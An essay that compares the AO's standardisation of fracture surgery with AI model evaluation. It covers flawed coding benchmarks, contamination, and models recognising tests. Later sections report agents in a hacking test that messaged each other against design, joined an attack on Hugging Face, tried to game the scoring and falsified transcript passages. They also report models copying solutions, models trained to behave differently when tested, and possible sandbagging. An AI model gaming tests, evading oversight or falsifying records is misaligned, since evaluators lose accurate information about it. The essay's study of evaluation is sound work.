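In the model, surgery for a broken radius raises medical costs by 4,500 francs per patient and reduces the cost of lost work by 18,200 francs, a net saving of 13,700 francs compared with a world without the surgery. About four in five of these fractures are at the wrist, so the trials can be used to check that part of the estimate.

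In the model, wrist patients miss two months of work if all goes well and have a 5 percent chance of complications, whether they are treated with surgery or plaster. But it sets the time off work after a complication at four months for surgery and 52 months for plaster. That assumption accounts for the whole difference in lost work, an average of 2.4 months per patient (5 percent of 48 months), or about 12,800 francs at the median Swiss wage.

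In the British wrist trial, patients whose cast failed had surgery within weeks and seem to have recovered as well as the others. They did not spend four years off work, because surgery was available. If the model assumed that a failed cast led to four months of lost work instead of 52, wrist surgery for everyone would lose money. The model also assumes that 90 percent of wrist fractures need surgery, based on current practice, which the trial called into question.

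Correcting the radius figure would take at most 77 billion off the total, since the leg accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. In the model, patients who break the middle of the shin are off work for six months with plaster and five with surgery if all goes well. If there is a complication, they are off work for 299 months with plaster and nine with surgery. Before discounting, about 94 percent of the saving in working time comes from the one in twenty plaster patients who have a complication and never work again.

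That assumption is less extreme for legs than for wrists, because SUVA was paying pensions to 40 percent of its patients with broken shins in 1945. Many of those patients could presumably do some work, though. When the researchers assumed less severe disability, the saving for people under 65 fell from 856 billion francs to 602 billion. Their estimates for this group ranged from 360 billion to 1,213 billion, so 925 billion should not be described as "at least".

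The estimate of lives saved is weaker still. It rests on an assumption, based on expert opinion, that 60 percent of old people with a broken hip would die within a year without surgery. The model keeps that rate fixed for all sixty years, while the death rate after surgery falls from 40 to 27 percent. Better nursing and drugs would surely have saved some patients in traction too, but the whole improvement is counted as a benefit of surgery. Lowering the assumed death rate without surgery to 50 percent cuts the life-years saved among old people from 73 million to 56 million.

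The model also leaves out shoulder fractures, because the best treatment for them is disputed. Surgery for broken legs probably saved a great deal of money and suffering, but the estimate doesn't justify operating on fractures where a cast or sling works as well.

### What early standardisation cost and gained

The main harm came from surgery becoming routine for some fractures before anyone knew whether it helped. Based on the ankle trial, for every 1,000 older people who start with a cast instead of surgery, about 80 would avoid an infection or an open wound, but about 190 would need an operation later.

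Those figures don't apply directly to 1965, because the trial used a newer kind of cast. Older casts often let the bones slip or caused sores. The AO's surgeons may have been right that surgery was better than the plaster available to them. But once surgeons were used to operating, they had less reason to look for a better cast.

Early standardisation also made some later trials easier. Willett and colleagues did not have to teach the operation, and could define it as surgery by internationally recognised principles, citing an AO textbook. In the trial comparing wires with plates, 244 surgeons operated on 461 patients, and 88 percent of the surgeons treated fewer than three. This was possible only because British surgeons already knew both operations. The *Protocol for the ProFHER trial* also required surgeons to use techniques they knew well, so that beginners' mistakes would not distort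 the result.

Surgeons in these trials usually chose their own plates, screws and wires, so shared training seems to have helped more than the matched set. An identical implant is useful when researchers want to isolate one difference. *Minimally invasive percutaneous osteosynthesis versus ORIF* describes a Chinese trial that compared heel surgery through small cuts with surgery through one large cut, using the same AO plate in every patient. The AO's fracture codes also helped, because the Swedish researchers used them to separate shattered wrists from simpler breaks.

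As surgeons operated more, they got less practice at treating fractures without surgery. For the ankle trial, surgeons had to learn the new cast in a one-hour session with a video, or work under someone who had done so. Since the training was so short, the trial could have come much earlier if someone had developed the cast sooner.

*Implementation of research evidence in orthopaedics* (Reeves, Chan and colleagues, 2019) used English hospital records from 2003 to 2017 to examine how practice changed around three of these trials. Surgeons began using wires for more wrist fractures at about the time the wrist trial was recruiting, well before its results came out. They were also treating more shoulder fractures with slings before PROFHER reported. Surgeons had apparently already begun to doubt both operations, and those doubts may have led to the trials.

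Ankle surgery in people over 60 kept increasing during the trial and after its results appeared, though the records covered only about a year after publication. Reeves and colleagues suggest that surgeons find it harder to give up a technique they have mastered than to stop prescribing a drug. Hospitals would also have had to train plaster technicians to apply the new cast.

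## How testing an AI model differs from fixing a bone

A plate holds a broken bone together, while an AI evaluation only produces information about a model. AI models and tests also change much more from year to year than steel and bone do. These differences weaken parts of the comparison with the AO, though one makes the evaluators' job easier.

### A wrong score can go unnoticed

When a plate fails, the patient usually finds out, because the leg hurts and an X-ray shows the bent metal or the gap in the bone. A wrong test score does harm only when someone relies on it, for example by releasing a model they should have held back, and even then they may blame something else.

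Faults in a popular test can last a long time. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, with three experts checking each one, and removed those that looked faulty. For the next year and a half, companies used the benchmark to show how good their models were at programming.

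In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults had survived. The company had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Most of the faulty problems had automatic checks that rejected correct answers. One check required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair could fail.

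That makes about 82 faulty problems. If all of them were impossible, a perfect model would have scored 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Scores had been rising slowly, and a reader could easily have thought the models were reaching their limits when in fact the test was running out of problems they could pass.

OpenAI started looking for faults in the test because progress had slowed. Faults that increased scores would have raised less suspicion, and the audit was unlikely to find them because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

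The AO was not much better placed than AI evaluators to answer its most important question. X-rays showed its surgeons which plates had broken, but no X-ray could show that an older patient's ankle would have worked just as well after a cast. Surgeons who saw a neatly healed ankle had no reason to doubt the operation until a trial compared the two treatments.

### Tests go out of date within months

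Surgeons used the AO's first compression plate for more than ten years before a better one joined the standard range in 1971. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, which had longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on a coding test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden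 check required two.

The top score can't have measured skill alone. A model that scores 80.3 percent has passed 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some checks were too weak to detect an incomplete repair, and a model can also guess or remember a missing requirement.

Changing the test can also change the ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer test in June. OpenAI's programming agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.5, went from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. The jump came from the change of test rather than from progress by OpenAI.

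The AO could release a plate in stages over several years because the plate would still be useful at the end. If a committee of evaluators took that long to approve a benchmark, the benchmark would no longer distinguish between models. Models also change. Fathom contrasts a physical product, which behaves the same from one day to the next, with an AI system, which may behave differently a month after passing its evaluation.

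Evaluators can still track progress if they run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, much as the AO offered its new plate in both the old metal and the new.

### Publishing a test wears it out

A plate does not get weaker when thousands of surgeons use the same design, but a published benchmark can become less useful over time, much as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. Companies train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet. If that includes the benchmark's questions and answers, the model may learn them, and its score then partly measures memory. Evaluators call this contamination.

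OpenAI tested whether models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training. It had GPT-5 prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, with up to 15 turns to find wording that drew out remembered details. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini gave details of a repair, including line numbers, from only the problem's reference number.

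GPT-5 had seen the answers, so its questions could have given them away. OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for such leaks, and staff then read through those cases. The experiment shows that models from three companies were contaminated, but not how many points the contamination added to their scores.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, which gives a rough idea of how much contamination may have raised scores. In one, the description left out an option that the hidden check required, but the model's reasoning included the fact that the software had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, and the best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, but contamination could plausibly account for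 a gain of that size.

Some models also copied the correct solution from the project's saved history during the test, which led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators can prevent this more easily than contamination, because they can remove the history before the test starts.

Evaluators can guard against contamination by keeping their questions private, but then outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes. The company also receives the questions whenever an evaluator sends them to its model. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each set of questions once it is no longer in use, so that others can check the old results while the current questions stay secret.

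The AO wanted every hospital to use the same screws. AI evaluators also benefit from sharing their software and scoring rules, but each time they share their test questions, those questions become less useful for testing.

### Models can recognise a test

Bone heals the same way whether or not a researcher is watching, but an AI model can behave differently when tested, as a surgeon may take more care in front of a camera. A model might behave well only when it recognises a test, or do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities.

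In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. Their measure was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1, and the best model reached 0.83. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Every model scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest from each of the three big companies was its best:

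| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Part of the rise in Anthropic's scores probably reflects model size, because its lowest score came from a small model. The 2025 and 2026 figures are also not directly comparable, since the transcripts and questions changed. These researchers asked the models outright, so the results show whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but not how often it would consider the possibility unprompted.

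Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes about 2,900 simulated investigations of the model's behaviour. In about 6 percent of the transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, such as a very obvious fraud. The real rate of recognition may be higher, because a model can detect a test without writing that down.

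Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 could tell completely invented conversations from real use. It had more trouble recognising tests built from Anthropic staff's real programming sessions, although the result depended on how Anthropic measured it. So evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by making them more like real work, but this takes more effort than inventing a story.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic had seen only modest effects in Sonnet 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises findings on both sides. Knecht and colleagues found that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, so the problem is possible. They could make it act normally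 during a test by adjusting its internal activity, but outside evaluators usually lack the access to do this to a company's model.

The uncertainty alone has already led evaluators to withhold some results. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's reason for withholding full results from tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave the model chances to commit blackmail and attempt a murder, but in all three basic scenarios it often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the scenarios when it wrote nothing about them, and did not trust its behaviour there to be typical. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to know it was in a test.

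In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

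This started partly because many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They also expected the scoring software to check how they had reached their answers, though as far as METR knew, it did not. An easier cheat would probably have worked, but their mistaken belief led them to try a more ambitious one.

They also looked for ways to alter the record. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR assessed contained small falsified passages. Evaluators depend on transcripts much as surgeons depend on X-rays, which a bone cannot alter. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

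The AO made its operations as predictable as possible, and a patient is no worse off if the surgeon does exactly what the textbook shows. But an evaluator who always uses the same scenarios makes it easier for the model to recognise the test. Evaluators should therefore agree on how to run and score tests, but vary the scenarios.

### No course, no set

The AO could make surgeons take a course before buying its instruments because it controlled the supply. Nobody controls the supply of testing software, so if an evaluators' association refused it to beginners, they would get it from another website.

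Fewer testers have access to models that the public can't use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. METR and the British institute did test it, but only through private arrangements.

Even Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, was partly closed to testers. Vals AI, a testing company, found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place on about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included such answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Testers needed Anthropic's help to find out what Claude Fable 5 itself could do with a dangerous question.

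Developers could therefore copy the AO's rule by giving early access only to evaluators who had passed a practical course. The rule would still work if the software were free, because even experts would need permission to use the model. It would also give developers some assurance that testers could protect confidential information and would not mistake a broken test for a weak model.

The trouble is that the company under test controls the access. The AO's surgeons decided who could buy tools for treating somebody else's patients, and had nothing to fear from a well-trained buyer. A developer may prefer an evaluator who finds less. METR's visit to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much a host can decide, even a helpful one:

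- OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate.
- The visit was meant to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total, and gave them more transcripts when they said the first ones were incomplete.
- OpenAI could remove any private information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than a hundred.

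METR took no payment, but it admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders. It said this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. This suggests that evaluators would face even more pressure if developers ran their training. If access is to depend on training, somebody other than the developers should run the course and decide who passes.

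The objection that Swiss surgeons raised in 1960 would still apply. Any such rule keeps out some capable people, and this one would probably exclude capable evaluators from smaller countries who cannot afford to travel to a course.

### Experiments on tests are cheap

Evaluators have a clear advantage over surgeons because they can test a model on the same problem many times, while a surgeon cannot treat the same fracture afresh. The British ankle trial needed 620 patients and 24 hospitals to compare two treatments. OpenAI ran o3 64 times on every problem in its benchmark to find the ones the model did not solve reliably.

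Evaluators can also give the same model the same task under two different protocols. The second attempt is not affected by the first, provided the evaluator starts a new session and clears the files. Each task then acts as its own comparison, and luck matters less. Suppose an evaluator tries plain and detailed instructions on the same 200 tasks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed with both | 114 |
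| Passed only with detailed instructions | 26 |
| Passed only with plain instructions | 10 |
| Failed with both | 50 |

The model passes 140 of 200 tasks (70 percent) with detailed instructions and 124 (62 percent) with plain ones. If two evaluators had got these scores on separate sets of 200 tasks, the margin of error on the 8-point gap would be about 9 points, and chance could explain the gap. Here the model did the same tasks with both sets of instructions, so only the 36 tasks where the results differ add uncertainty. The standard error is √(36 − 16²/200) / 200, or 2.9 points. That makes the margin of error about 6 points, so the detailed instructions very probably helped.

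Li and colleagues used a larger design of this kind, in which six models each judged real conversations from all six, with about 50 conversations for each pairing of judge and source model. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so an evaluator who mixed conversations from different models could rank the judges wrongly. Testing surgeons in the same way would require every surgeon to operate on every patient.

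They also found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's ability to spot tests by up to 0.08. That is more than the 0.05 gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the same study, so a careless choice of questions could hide a real improvement.

The AO's surgeons had some excuse for standardising first and running trials later, because surgical trials were hard to arrange. AI evaluators can often check whether three attempts give a steadier score than one, or whether an AI grader is too lenient, before they write the standard.

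Experiments on testing protocols have limits. Long tasks are expensive, and METR used about $400,000 of free computing credit in its August investigation. A protocol that works best on one model may not suit the next, so evaluators have to repeat their experiments. Tests can also cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. And an experiment can show which instructions give higher or steadier scores, but not whether those scores predict how the model will behave after release.

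### The part done by people

Someone defending the comparison could reply that the AO standardised a procedure as well as plates: how to plan the operation, which hole to drill first, when to stop tightening, what to record and when to check the patient again. Evaluation is also a procedure that people carry out, and the differences between steel and software matter much less to that part of the work.

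I think this reply is mostly right, and OpenAI's two audits support it. SWE-bench Verified lasted eighteen months and the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five, but the method of checking them carried over. In both audits, several engineers judged each suspicious task independently, and others looked again at doubtful cases. In the second, the engineers also had to form their own opinion before using the software's analysis, so that it did not sway them. These habits would be just as useful for checking a medical test or a future benchmark.

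Evaluators still need some habits they may have learned in 2023, including saving some questions for the final score, reading the transcripts of surprising results, and writing down every change to a protocol with its reason and effect, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises.

Other skills, such as finding the wording that gets the best results from a particular model, go out of date much faster. But surgeons have had to relearn things too, as when the AO stopped asking them to fit the pieces of a shattered bone shaft together exactly.
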